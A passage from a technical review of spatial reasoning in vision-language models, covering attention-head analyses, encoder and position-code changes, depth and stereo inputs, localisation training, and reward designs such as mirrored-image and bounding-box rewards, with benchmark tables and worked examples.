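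This seems to conflict with the token-replacement result, which suggested that models hardly need the objects' tokens to judge relations. One possible reason is that an average token can take in information from earlier visual tokens as it passes through the language model, and the question tokens can then attend to that information at the object's usual position. Blocking attention cuts off access to that position completely. If this is right, replacement underestimates how much the model relies on the objects' tokens, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

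### Separate attention heads for boxes and relations?

Each layer divides its attention among several heads, which compute their own weights and can specialise. To find the heads that matter, Liu and colleagues used up to 50 pairs of pictures per model, one with the target and one without. They ran the model on the picture without the target and copied in the output of a single head from the run on the complete picture. They scored the head by how much of the lost performance it restored:

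MF = (L_base − L_patched) / (L_base − L_source)

L is the model's loss on the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. If the loss is 2.0 without the target, 0.5 with it and 1.4 after copying one head's output, that head's score is (2.0 − 1.4)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.4, so copying it restored 40% of the difference.

Most heads scored close to zero. The researchers compared the highest-scoring heads for localisation with those for relations and found few in both lists. For comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads (28 in each of 28 layers), so two random lists of 50 would share 50 × 50/784 ≈ 3.2 heads on average.

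| Model | Heads | Shared in the top 10 (random lists) | Shared in the top 50 (random lists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 784 | 2 (0.1) | 3 (3.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1,024 | 2 (0.1) | 7 (2.4) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1,600 | 3 (0.1) | 3 (1.6) |

The top tens share far more heads than random lists would, so the two tasks have a small common core. For Qwen2.5-VL, the top 50s overlap only as much as random lists would. The other heads could be specialised, as Liu and colleagues believe, or 50 pairs of pictures could have been too few to rank them reliably.

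Removing the top-ranked localisation heads reduced localisation performance fastest, and removing the top-ranked relation heads reduced relation accuracy fastest, so the rankings are informative. But relation accuracy also dropped sharply without the localisation heads. The two tasks therefore overlap more than the short list of shared heads suggests, and the model seems to need some of the heads that help it find objects even when it doesn't have to produce a box. *Attention in Space* (2026) also found that few heads have spatial functions in several model families, and that removing them lowered performance.

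### When a coarse position is enough

A model can lose the exact edges of an object and still usually tell left from right. Qwen2.5-VL got 94.8% of the relations right even when it could rarely produce an acceptable box for the target. Losing the coarse layout does far more damage. When Cui and colleagues removed the columns from the encoder's code, left-right accuracy fell to chance.

How precisely a model must locate an object depends on the scene. The photographs in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* show two objects, with no others that fit the same description, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the result holds in crowded scenes. They also excluded "on" and "under", which often depend on whether two objects touch. In a GuessWhat?! photograph of several cows standing close together, an error of two patches can pick out the wrong cow and change the answer to "is it the one on the left?"

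## Remedies in architecture: encoders, position codes and region inputs

If a patch-based model gets left and right from its encoder's position code, a better encoder or code should improve its spatial answers. Researchers have tried both, and have also given models cropped regions, depth, a second camera and extra steps before the answer. Nearly all of these changes raised some score. But a score can also rise because the model got more visual tokens or more training, or because it guesses better, and many of the experiments lack a comparison that would rule out these explanations.

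### A different encoder for LLaVA

LLaVA-1.5 uses the image encoder from CLIP, which learned by matching whole images with their captions. That training does little to make the encoder preserve precise layout. In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced it with three other encoders. SigLIP also learned by matching whole images with captions. SigLIP2 added tasks such as predicting hidden parts of an image, but only in the last 20% of its training. AIMv2 learned to generate image patches and text piece by piece, so the details of each patch mattered from the start.

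They also made a version of each encoder, including CLIP, with a two-dimensional rotary code. They kept the same 7-billion-parameter language model and LLaVA training data, and shrank every training image to 256 × 256 pixels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the two-dimensional code. MMVP consists of pictures that CLIP tends to confuse, and TopViewRS tests how well models read maps seen from above.

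| Encoder | MMVP | CV-Bench 2D | VSR | TopViewRS | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (plain LLaVA-1.5) | 57.7 → 51.3 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 38.4 → 28.3 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 43.3 → 50.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 34.9 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 51.3 → 56.0 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

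Alam and colleagues credit AIMv2 with the most consistent improvements, but unmodified LLaVA-1.5 beat all seven modified versions on MMVP, CV-Bench 2D and TopViewRS. The one large gain was in counting, where AIMv2 raised CountBenchQA from 46.8% to 73.9%. On TallyQA, another counting test, it raised the score only from 70.7% to 71.0%. Alam and colleagues suspect that the captions in AIMv2's training data helped with counting. If so, the gain is little evidence that AIMv2 handles layout better.

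The two-dimensional position code had a more consistent effect. For every encoder, it raised the VSR score by 1.4 to 4.1 points and lowered the scores on both counting tests. VSR tests spatial relations, so the code should help there, but the best version reached only 60.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1%, though it was trained on different data.

Adding a position code could easily do harm here. It mostly repeated information from the encoders' existing code, and the encoders had been pretrained without the new one. Alam and colleagues plan to test whether the new code also conflicts with the language model's own position code.

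Their largest gain on GQA probably came from more answers matching the format that the scoring accepted. With SigLIP, the two-dimensional code raised the overall score from 25.6% to 38.4%, and the score on questions that offer a choice of answers from 17.0% to 55.2%. A model that picked one of two offered answers at random would get about half right, so 17.0% suggests that many answers came in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Plain LLaVA-1.5 also got only 33.2% on GQA here, compared with 61.5% in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

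The same team, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), reports the same spatial scores in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* but interprets them more cautiously. They conclude that encoder training and position codes "shape spatial behavior, but do not fully resolve it", and name image resolution as an untested influence. The released LLaVA-1.5 takes images 336 pixels wide, so if the plain row in the table is that model, part of its lead may come from higher image resolution.

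### Shorter visual tokens and earlier layers

Qi and colleagues rescale the encoder's output without changing the encoder itself. They attribute the weak effect of the position code to the vector length of visual tokens, so they rescale each one to about the average length of a text token, 0.83. A visual token of length 83 shrinks by a factor of 100 but keeps its direction.

A second version also takes features from layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the encoder, because earlier layers keep more local detail. Both versions went through LLaVA's full training again on the original data.

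For a test without familiar scenes, Qi and colleagues drew 500 pictures of two to six coloured shapes in random places and wrote 3,000 questions about them. Absolute questions are about position in the image, such as what colour is at the bottom, and relative questions are about the position of one shape relative to another, such as whether the circle is below the square. Each of the first two rows of the table is an average of three categories.

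| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled tokens | Rescaled tokens, earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, absolute position | 76.3% | 79.6% | 83.4% |
| Shapes, relative position | 36.9% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| GQA | 61.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| VQAv2 | 78.2% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| POPE | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.7% |

Extra training data can't explain these gains, and a layout prior doesn't help with the shapes because they are placed at random. Rescaling also adds no tokens. But the gains from rescaling alone are small, and it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on relative questions about shapes without colours.

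The relative scores are also strangely low. Guessing gets 50% on a yes/no question such as the one about the circle. If most relative questions have that form, all three models did worse than guessing, and part of the improvement could come from correcting a bias in how they answer.

To check the mechanism, Qi and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads over the picture. On the shapes, their measure rose from 0.76 to 0.90 after rescaling and fell to 0.72 when they added the earlier layers. They conclude that rescaling makes the language model search more places, while the earlier layers supply position directly and reduce the need to search. That is plausible, but wider attention doesn't prove that the position code now matters. A more direct test would be to shuffle the rescaled model's visual tokens. If the position code now matters, accuracy should fall further than the original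 model's did.

The method requires complete retraining. Qi and colleagues call their rescaling overly simple and suspect that tokens with large norms may be useful for questions about three-dimensional scenes.

### Corrections at answer time

Steering attention requires no retraining. In their 2025 experiments on LLaVA, Chen, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the attention scores of image tokens by a factor while the model was answering. If the only two tokens are a mug's patch with a score of 2 and a background patch with a score of 1, the mug gets 73% of the attention. Doubling both scores raises its share to 88%, and halving them lowers it to 62%.

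Doubling attention helps if it already falls on the right object and hurts if it falls on the wrong one, so the method sharpens attention when the model is confident and spreads it when it isn't. This raised accuracy on some sets of photographs. However, the method depends on the model's confidence being informative, which it often isn't when models write bounding boxes. Someone also has to choose the scaling factors, and if they tune them on questions like those in the test, part of the gain could come from the tuning.

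Another kind of correction asks the same question several ways. Some methods combine a model's answers for the original and a flipped picture, or for a question and its copy with the objects exchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest that these methods help because many wrong answers stay the same after a swap. The arithmetic is simple if we write b for a model's fixed preference for "left" and e for the evidence from the picture, both as log-odds:

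original question: b + e
objects exchanged: b − e
half the difference: e

With b = 1.2 and e = −0.8, the model answers "left" to both versions, since the scores 0.4 and 2.0 are both positive. Taking half the difference between the scores cancels the prior and leaves −0.8, so the corrected answer to the original question is "right".

The subtraction can even correct a model that only reports where each object lies in the picture. If the cup is far to the left and the plate slightly to the left, the model outputs "left" for both, but more strongly for the cup. The difference then gives the correct relation, although the model never compared the two objects. So a gain from this method shows that the model had position information but a bias was hiding it. The method needs at least one more pass through the model, and it can't help if e is zero.

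### Regions placed in the text

A region input gives the model an object's visual features directly, so the model doesn't have to work out which patches a set of coordinates refers to. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes Ferret, an earlier model of this kind, as combining coordinates with visual features from the region.

A model can identify an object from one region's features, but to judge the object's spatial relation to a landmark, it also needs the landmark's region and the relative position of the two. The target's crop in GuessWhat?!, for example, does not include the landmark.

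NVIDIA's GR3D, which Cheng, Fu and colleagues, in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling*, describe, inserts regions while it is answering. Asked for the distance between two bottles, it goes through these steps:

1. It writes "the left bottle is at" and then the bottle's box as text.
2. A region encoder turns the picture inside that box into one token.
3. The system inserts the token into the sentence, and the model continues from there.
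4. It repeats this for the right bottle and then gives the distance.

During training, the inserted token comes from the true box, but during use it comes from the box the model has just written. If that box is wrong, the rest of the answer is based on the wrong object.

GR3D builds on NVILA-Lite-8B. Its first training stage improved general spatial understanding and localisation, and the second taught it to locate objects before predicting 3D boxes.

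| Test | NVILA-Lite-8B | GR3D, stage 1 | GR3D, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, which point is nearer | 73.4% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| CV-Bench, relations | 93.4% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| CV-Bench, depth | 92.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| SAT (spatial questions) | 62.6% | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| POPE | 88.1% | 88.2% | 87.0% |

The gains came with new training data, including 97,000 examples of reasoning with boxes and 780,000 of 3D detection, so the table can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. The model also lost part of its gain on SAT in the second stage.

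The best evidence that inserting regions helps comes from BLINK's 124 depth questions. GR3D got 94.4% right when it wrote boxes and received region tokens before answering, up from 87.9%, a gain of eight questions. However, this format also makes the model write coordinates and take more steps, so the gain may not come from the region tokens themselves. Inserting a token from a random part of the picture instead would test whether the region's content matters.

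Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the boxes contribute to correct answers. On the MM-GCoT benchmark, GR3D gave the right answer 78.3% of the time and a good box 74.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.1% on answers and 64.3% on boxes when it answered first. When it had to write the box first, its boxes improved to 72.6% but its answers fell to 52.0%, so writing a box before answering isn't enough by itself to improve answers. GR3D's better scores on both measures don't show that its better boxes caused its better answers.

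The main ablation covers 3D detection, where the model predicts a 3D box around an object. Locating the object in the image before predicting the box raised average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 30.2 to 42.3 on SUN-RGBD, a set of indoor scenes. This supports the two-step design for boxes but doesn't test it on questions about spatial relations.

### Depth and a second camera

A single picture leaves an object's size and distance ambiguous. In a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels, a bed 1.9 metres long, seen side-on from three metres away, and a one-third-scale copy seen from one metre are both about 507 pixels long (800 × 1.9/3 and 800 × 0.633/1). A model that answers "1.9 metres" to both is relying on the typical length of a bed, as Gemini-2.5-Pro did with the miniature one.

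The obvious remedy is to add depth, which *SD-VLM* (2025) does with a position code that includes each point's depth. It beats GPT-4o and InternVL3-78B, both now old, by about 26% on MSMU-Bench. But *SD-VLM* introduces the depth code together with a training dataset, and the benchmark comes from the same project as that dataset, so the model's lead over models without that training doesn't show how much the code contributed. *DK-VLM* (2026) builds three-dimensional geometry into the attention calculation and has the best average among the compared models on six spatial benchmarks, but it too adds a new kind of training, with supervised intermediate steps.

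A model may also ignore the depth it receives, as LXMERT did with reversed captions. *Render to Reason* (2026) suggests this happens because ordinary visual features are already enough to answer many spatial questions, so training on questions and answers does little to make the model use the geometry input. The paper therefore adds a task in which the model must predict how the scene would look from a new viewpoint, with each part labelled by object type.

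*GeoReader* (2026) freezes the language model and trains small modules to translate geometric features into a form the model can interpret. It then alters the geometry and finds that the model uses it. This result is easier to interpret because the frozen language model can't have learned new answering habits, although the added modules could have.

A second camera provides evidence that a single picture lacks. If two cameras side by side are a distance B apart and have focal length f, a point that shifts by d pixels between their pictures lies at depth

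Z = fB/d

With f = 800 pixels and B = 0.1 metres, the full-size bed at three metres shifts by 27 pixels and the miniature at one metre by 80 pixels, although the two look the same in a single picture.

In *StereoVLM*, Xu (2026) trained a vision-language model on stereo image pairs. The model learned to match points between the two pictures, then to estimate how far they shift, then their depth, and then to answer spatial questions. Training on shifts carried over to new environments much better than training directly on depth. This makes sense because the shift is visible in the pictures, while depth also depends on the cameras. On Xu's own benchmark, 95.17% of the model's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, the usual standard for accuracy.

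Xu's interventions indicate that the model needs valid geometry between the two views, and that neither the additional visual tokens nor semantic priors alone can explain its performance. Few of the other remedies have been tested with a control of this kind. Tokens and priors may still contribute, however, and the result applies to Xu's benchmark. The training also raised scores on five other spatial benchmarks by an average of 3.54 points and a robot's success at simulated kitchen tasks by 4.3 points, but the interventions don't show how much of those gains came from geometry and how much from additional training.

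### Learning to follow a pointing finger

In conversation, people often say "this cup" and point. The models in *MM-Conv* tended to draw their box around the pointing hand, so recognising the hand isn't enough to locate the object. Li and colleagues trained models to work out the direction of the finger first.

Their model generates five internal vectors between the question and the answer. It feeds each one back in as input for the next, without turning it into words. During training, the first vector must predict the position of the fingertip and the direction of the finger. The direction is measured on the grid of visual tokens. Suppose the grid is 32 tokens wide and 24 high, the finger's base is at (440, 680) and its tip at (500, 600) on a scale of 0 to 1000. The step from base to tip is then

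(32 × 60/1000, 24 × −80/1000) = (1.92, −1.92)

so the finger points up and to the right at 45 degrees. Without the correction for the grid's shape, the direction would be too steep.

Each of the other four vectors must match the average visual features of a quarter of the target's tokens. The tokens are grouped by whether their row and column numbers are even or odd, so each group samples the whole object. The labels are needed only in training.

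The table gives the mean IoU between predicted and true boxes on EgoPoint-Ground, a set of pictures taken from the pointing person's viewpoint. People scored 0.805.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reasoning in words | Five supervised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.546 | 0.538 | 0.575 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.516 | 0.533 | 0.701 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.750 | – | 0.778 |

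Li and colleagues report gains over ordinary fine-tuning of 17.5 and 21.1 points for the first two models and 2.8 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The baselines for the first two may be weak, because ordinary fine-tuning barely changed those models but more than doubled the score of Qwen3.5-4B. The 2.8-point gain is probably a fairer estimate.

They also tested parts of the method on Qwen3.5-4B, including on harder pictures with several similar objects or complex scenes.

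| Version | All pictures | Similar objects | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.750 | 0.361 | 0.536 |
| Finger vector only | 0.747 | 0.286 | 0.558 |
| Four target vectors only | 0.764 | 0.369 | 0.597 |
| All five | 0.778 | 0.421 | 0.551 |

The finger vector helped most in pictures with similar objects, but only when combined with the target vectors. In complex scenes, adding it to the target vectors lowered the score. People scored 0.856 on the pictures with similar objects, about twice the model's 0.421.

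Extra steps alone probably don't explain the 2.8-point gain. When Li and colleagues kept four vectors but grouped the target's tokens by quadrant or at random, the score fell to 0.728 and 0.735 respectively, below ordinary fine-tuning. Nine vectors also did worse than four. But these differences are about as large as the gain, and Li and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work. Training with five unsupervised vectors, or with finger directions taken from other pictures, would show more clearly whether the geometry matters.

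On a second dataset, YouRefIt, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 69.6% to 77.6%. The lower figure is for the model before any training on the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the five vectors from that of fine-tuning.

### Gains and controls compared

| Change | Clearest gain | Explanations the controls exclude | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
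| AIMv2 encoder in LLaVA | CountBenchQA, 46.8% → 73.9% | Different LLaVA training data | The encoder's own training data; image resolution |
| Two-dimensional code in LLaVA | VSR, up 1.4 to 4.1 points | Different LLaVA training data | Better guessing, with scores near 50% |
| Rescaled visual tokens | CV-Bench 2D, 56.6% → 59.9% | Extra tokens; extra data | Causes other than the position code |
| Region tokens in GR3D | BLINK depth, 87.9% → 94.4% | None of the three | Extra steps and tokens; written coordinates |
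| Second camera in StereoVLM | Five other benchmarks, up 3.54 points on average | On Xu's own benchmark, extra tokens or priors alone | Extra training, for the five other benchmarks |
| Supervised vectors for pointing | Mean IoU, 0.750 → 0.778 | Extra steps alone, in part | Variation between runs |

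## Remedies in training: position data, contrast pairs and rewards

Researchers have also tried to improve spatial answers by changing a model's training but not its architecture. Their methods differ in how strongly they force the model to use position. A model that has learned to write down where objects are can still answer the next question from language priors, but a model that gives the same answer regardless of the image can't get a left-right question right for both a photograph and its mirror image.

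### Teaching a model to state locations

Ranasinghe, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs*, took a LLaVA-style model and added 200,000 training examples built from the object boxes in MS COCO. The examples had three forms:

- *Location prediction*: the question asks where an object is, and the answer gives its coordinates.
- *Negative prediction*: the question asks for an object that isn't in the picture, and the answer says so.
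- *Reverse location*: the prompt gives a point or a box, and the answer describes what is there.

They then asked 26,716 questions about COCO photographs in which the two objects were in opposite halves of the picture. The table shows accuracy for each correct answer.

| Model | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 86.1% | 4.7% | 50.4% | 48.6% |
| LLaVA | 84.5% | 36.5% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
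| After localisation training | 79.7% | 59.2% | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| The same, with two solved examples in the prompt | 90.4% | 61.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% |

The training reduced LLaVA's strong preference for "left". The log-odds sum used earlier, with e for the picture's evidence and b for the preference for "left", shows roughly by how much. Before training, e + b was 1.70 (84.5%) and e − b was −0.55 (36.5%), so e was 0.57 and b was 1.13. Training raised e by about half, to 0.87, and cut b by more than half, to 0.50. Adding two solved examples raised e to 1.36 but also raised b again, to 0.89.

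The gain in left-right accuracy from training is probably closer to nine points than to the 14 implied by the overall scores, which are 55.1% for LLaVA and 69.5% after training. LLaVA's separate scores for "left" and "right" average 60.5%, and the other rows imply that the two were about equally common, so its overall score should be near 60.5%.

It is still unclear where the model's bias toward "left" came from. "Left" appears in 0.37% of LLaVA's training conversations and "right" in 1.13%, so the model wasn't simply repeating the more common word, although the count for "right" may include uses that mean "correct".

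Accuracy on GQA rose from 44.7% to 47.3%, whereas LXMERT gained nothing on it from retraining with swapped captions. Location prediction alone added 0.5 points, negative prediction another 1.7 and reverse location the last 0.4. Most of the gain on general questions therefore came from learning to answer that an object is absent. LLaVA had answered "yes" to 98.8% of the questions in one part of POPE, and the retrained model did so for 56.2%. Ranasinghe and colleagues didn't test the three objectives separately on the left-right questions, so we can't tell which of them weakened the preference for "left". Training with points instead of boxes gave the same GQA score, which suggests that a coarse position was enough.

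### Spatial questions by the million

Photographs rarely come with spatial questions attached, so researchers began to generate them. SpatialVLM, an early example from 2024, runs ordinary web images through models that outline objects and estimate depth, then combines the results into a rough 3D reconstruction. Templates turn the reconstruction into questions with computed answers, such as "How far is A from B?" The pipeline produced two billion examples from 38 question types. SpatialRGPT, from the same year, built 8.7 million examples about marked regions of images.

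SpatialVLM's developers believed that models lacked spatial data and that the models' architecture wasn't the main problem. Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026) survey 28 works in *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They consider the evidence supportive but say it doesn't rule out other causes. They also point out that errors in the estimated geometry can carry over into the answers.

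Generated questions also reflect how objects are usually arranged. If cups are on tables in 50 photographs out of 51, template questions about where the cup is will have the answer "on" 98% of the time, and a model can learn to give that answer without using the image. Adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't change that ratio.

Sun, Albin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-LLaVA*, tried to weaken such cues by putting a number on each object in the picture and the same number after its name in the text. If a cup is on the floor beside a table, the numbers are meant to direct the model to where the cup actually is instead of where cups usually are. They used GPT-4o to turn captions of indoor scenes into 75,000 question-answer pairs, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them.

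| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B → Spatial-LLaVA 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B → Spatial-LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions from the same datasets | 64.17% → 71.62% | 66.22% → 76.13% |
| VSR, without further training | 52.95% → 53.60% | 52.37% → 56.14% |

On VSR, the smaller model answered eight more of the 1,222 questions correctly and the larger one 46 more, but both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The relations in VSR overlap little with those in the training data, so the model seems to have learned particular relations more than a general way of reading position. The scores on the home test are also less impressive than they look, because a model can score above 60% by favouring the more common answer. ALBEF, an older model, got 61.48% there although its recall, averaged over the two answers, was at chance.

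Sun and colleagues trained on single questions, because the answer to one question in a conversation can reveal the answer to the next. This keeps each answer tied to the picture, but it would leave out questions that a listener needs earlier answers to interpret, such as "In the middle?" in the oranges game.

Mallahnezhad and colleagues conclude that the order and design of training data can matter as well as the amount. The model SpatialLadder scored 43.9 on VSI-Bench, a video test, after learning first to find objects and then to answer spatial questions. It scored 42.7 when trained on spatial questions alone and 40.7 when everything was mixed together. SpatialThinker did better with about 7,000 examples and a reward for correct relations than with ordinary fine-tuning. In another project, training only on changes of viewpoint did little for performance on unrelated spatial tasks and sometimes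 made it worse.

Models also need training to use new kinds of input. Models trained with depth images got over 99% on one depth test, compared with 84% to 90% for models that received only ordinary images. But GPT-4o's score on questions about object position fell from 70.6 to 61.8 when it was given depth images it hadn't been fine-tuned to read.

The survey found that only 10 of the 28 works used a main test independent of their own data pipeline. Only one, SenseNova-SI, checked for shortcuts with probes such as questions without the image. For the other 27, better guessing may explain part of the gain.

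### Photographs and their mirror images

Mirroring a photograph reverses left and right but leaves almost everything else unchanged. Wang and Ling (2025) used this in *SVQA-R1* to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GPT-4o rewrote each question and answer to fit the mirrored picture. At first it often swapped "left" and "right" mechanically and produced contradictions, so Wang and Ling changed the prompt to make it check the result.

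How the question is rewritten decides whether the pair is any use. Take a photograph with a mug to the left of a plate.

| Question | Answer, original | Answer, mirrored | Best score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On which side of the plate is the mug?" | left | right | 1 of 2 |
| "Is the mug left of the plate?" | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| "Is the mug left of the plate?", changed to "right of" for the mirrored picture | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |
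| "How far is the mug from the plate?" | 30 cm | 30 cm | 2 of 2 |

The correct answer changes with the picture only in the first two rows. In the third, a model that always says "yes" is right both times. GPT-4o was allowed to rewrite the question as well as the answer, so the training data may contain pairs like the third.

Wang and Ling trained with a variant of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this case. Each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The basic reward is

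r = 0.5 rᶠ + 0.5 rˢ

where rᶠ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and rˢ measures how similar the answer is in meaning to the reference answer. The mirrored pair enters through the difference between the average similarity for the original picture and for the mirrored one:

Δ = mean(rˢ, original) − mean(rˢ, mirrored)

If Δ is positive, the reward for every original answer with a similarity above 0.5 falls by |Δ|. If Δ is negative, the penalty applies to the mirrored answers instead. For example, if the model answers "left" for both pictures and its answers score 1.0 on the original and 0.4 on the mirrored copy, Δ is 0.6 and the reward for the correct answers drops from 1.0 to 0.4.

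One difficulty is that the similarity score may barely change when the direction is wrong. Sun and colleagues found that a BERT text encoder gave 95% similarity between a sentence containing "left side" and the same sentence with "right side". Wang and Ling used a different encoder, but if it behaves the same way, the wrong answer scores 0.95 and Δ is only 0.05.

The other difficulty is that GRPO compares answers within a group:

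Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all eight answers say "left", subtracting the same penalty from each leaves them all exactly average, so nothing changes. When some of the eight are wrong, the penalty narrows the gap in reward between the correct answers and the wrong ones. Based on the published equations, I expect the penalty to do little against a habit. The mirrored pictures can still help if some of the eight answers to them say "right" and so score above average.

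The results are inconclusive. On Q-Spatial++, a set of 101 questions about distances, SVQA-R1 got 58.42% right, with any estimate within a factor of two counted as correct. The untrained model got 21.78% when asked to reason first and 48.51% when it wasn't, so the fairer comparison is with the higher score, which gives a gain of about ten points. The mirrored reward added six correct answers, although mirroring an image doesn't change distances. Wang and Ling suggest that it helped to require the same distance for the original and mirrored images.

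The mirrored reward added 0.42 points on the test set made by the same pipeline as the training data. On OpenSpaces, which differs more from the training data, the trained model scored 30.97%, while the untrained model scored 30.61% or 32.49%, depending on the prompt. The results include no separate score for left and right.

### When a correct answer earns the whole reward

Many training methods reward only the final answer, which can leave a strong language prior almost unchanged. Suppose a model answers that the cup is on the table 98% of the time, whatever the picture shows, and training samples four answers per question and favours those that score above the group's average. When the cup is on the table, all four answers are usually correct and get a reward of 1, so none beats the average. When the cup is under the table, there is a 92% chance (0.98⁴) that all four answers are still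 "on". They all get 0, and again the model doesn't change. In the remaining 8% of cases, at least one answer is "under" and training favours it, but pictures with the cup under the table are rare to begin with.

The reward also doesn't depend on how a model reached a correct answer. *SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly places a lamp behind and to the right of a girl but draws poor bounding boxes around both. Rewarding the answer reinforces the whole response, including the bad boxes.

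Their method adds a reward for the boxes that the model writes as it reasons:

r = R_answer + 0.2 R_format + g · R_boxes

R_boxes is higher when the boxes match those that Grounding DINO drew in advance, and when the model was confident about the digits it wrote. The factor g is 1 if the final answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. With a perfect format score, the four cases might look like this:

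| Final answer | R_boxes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | 1.90 |
| Right | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.23 |

Two correct answers can now earn different rewards, so the model can still learn from a group of four answers that all say "on". But this teaches it to draw better boxes, and a model could box the cup accurately and still say "on the table" out of habit. Similarly, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on correct instead of shuffled coordinates made no difference to its answers.

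Sultan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in both ways. OmniSpatial supplied the training questions, and SpatiaLab is the 1,400-question set that Wasi and colleagues built.

| Test | Before training | Reward without boxes | SpatialCORE | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSpatial | 43.90% | 45.92% | 48.46% | 92.63% |
| SpatiaLab | 44.78% | 46.21% | 47.91% | 87.57% |
| SpatiaLab, relative position | 51.88% | 54.25% | 58.49% | 91.51% |
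| OmniSpatial, another's viewpoint | 31.11% | 36.57% | 31.91% | 94.30% |

The gain was largest on questions about relative position, where boxes should help. On questions from another person's viewpoint, adding the box reward erased most of the gain from ordinary reward training. This fits the earlier point that two boxes don't show which way a person is facing.

The confidence term seems to matter most. Without it, accuracy on one group of OmniSpatial tasks fell from 56.33% to 52.33%, or about 12 questions if the group has 300, as the percentages imply. The version trained without the box reward scored about 53% on the same tasks in a separate run, so rewarding accurate boxes alone may have added nothing. Training made the model's confidence a guide to how accurate its boxes were, which it had not been before. The average overlap with the reference boxes was 77% for the quarter of boxes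 with the most certain digits and 36% for the least certain quarter.

#### Rewards without an answer key

Some training methods use unlabelled pictures and reward a model when several of its answers agree. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can strengthen a prior, because answers based on the same expectation easily agree. In the paper's example, a skateboard rests on a metal ledge, but models trained for agreement say it is on a ramp or on concrete.

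Despite the title, their method, VISE, doesn't reward attention. It has the model name an object in a picture and box it, then flips, crops or slightly rotates the picture and asks for the box again. The geometry of the change determines where the second box should be. On a scale of 0 to 1000, a mug at [100, 400, 300, 600] should move to [700, 400, 900, 600] after a flip. The reward is

R_geo = (GIoU + 1) / 2

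To compute GIoU, take the smallest box that encloses both the predicted and the correct box, find the fraction of it that neither covers, and subtract that fraction from the IoU. If a model repeats its first box, the IoU is 0. The enclosing box has an area of 800 × 200 = 160,000, and the two boxes cover 80,000 of it, so GIoU is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The reward is then 0.25, compared with 1 for a correct box.

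A model could also earn a reward of 1 by always boxing the centre of the picture. VISE therefore blurs the boxed region and gives a second reward if the model reports the object as visible before the blurring but not after. This mostly prevents the shortcut, although a model might learn to react to the blur itself.

Flipping an image could teach the model to ignore spatial words, because the description stays the same. If the description were "the mug on the left" and there were two mugs, the model would be rewarded for drawing a box around the one now on the right. The prompt calls for objects that are easy to identify, which should make such cases rare.

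After training on 4,000 unlabelled photographs, Qwen3-VL-2B gave on average 2.8% more attention to visual tokens while generating text. Its score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions resemble human ones, rose from 21.5 to 38.4 on COCO. METEOR, another caption measure, rose by only 1.1, so part of the CIDEr gain may come from style. Its GQA score rose from 58.25% to 59.41%. Larger models gained less, and the drop in invented objects was under half a point on the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with five points on the smallest. Venkatraman and colleagues didn't test spatial relations, so the effect on left-right answers is unknown.

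### The strongest models of 2026

General progress in models may help more than any of these remedies. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), ordinary vision-language models scored at chance on questions that people solve within seconds, while models built for reasoning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored close to perfect. But newer models aren't always better. On the dot patterns in Gazak and colleagues' Sophon test, GPT-4o scored 74.8%, while the later Grok-4.20 scored 49.8% because it kept giving the same answer.

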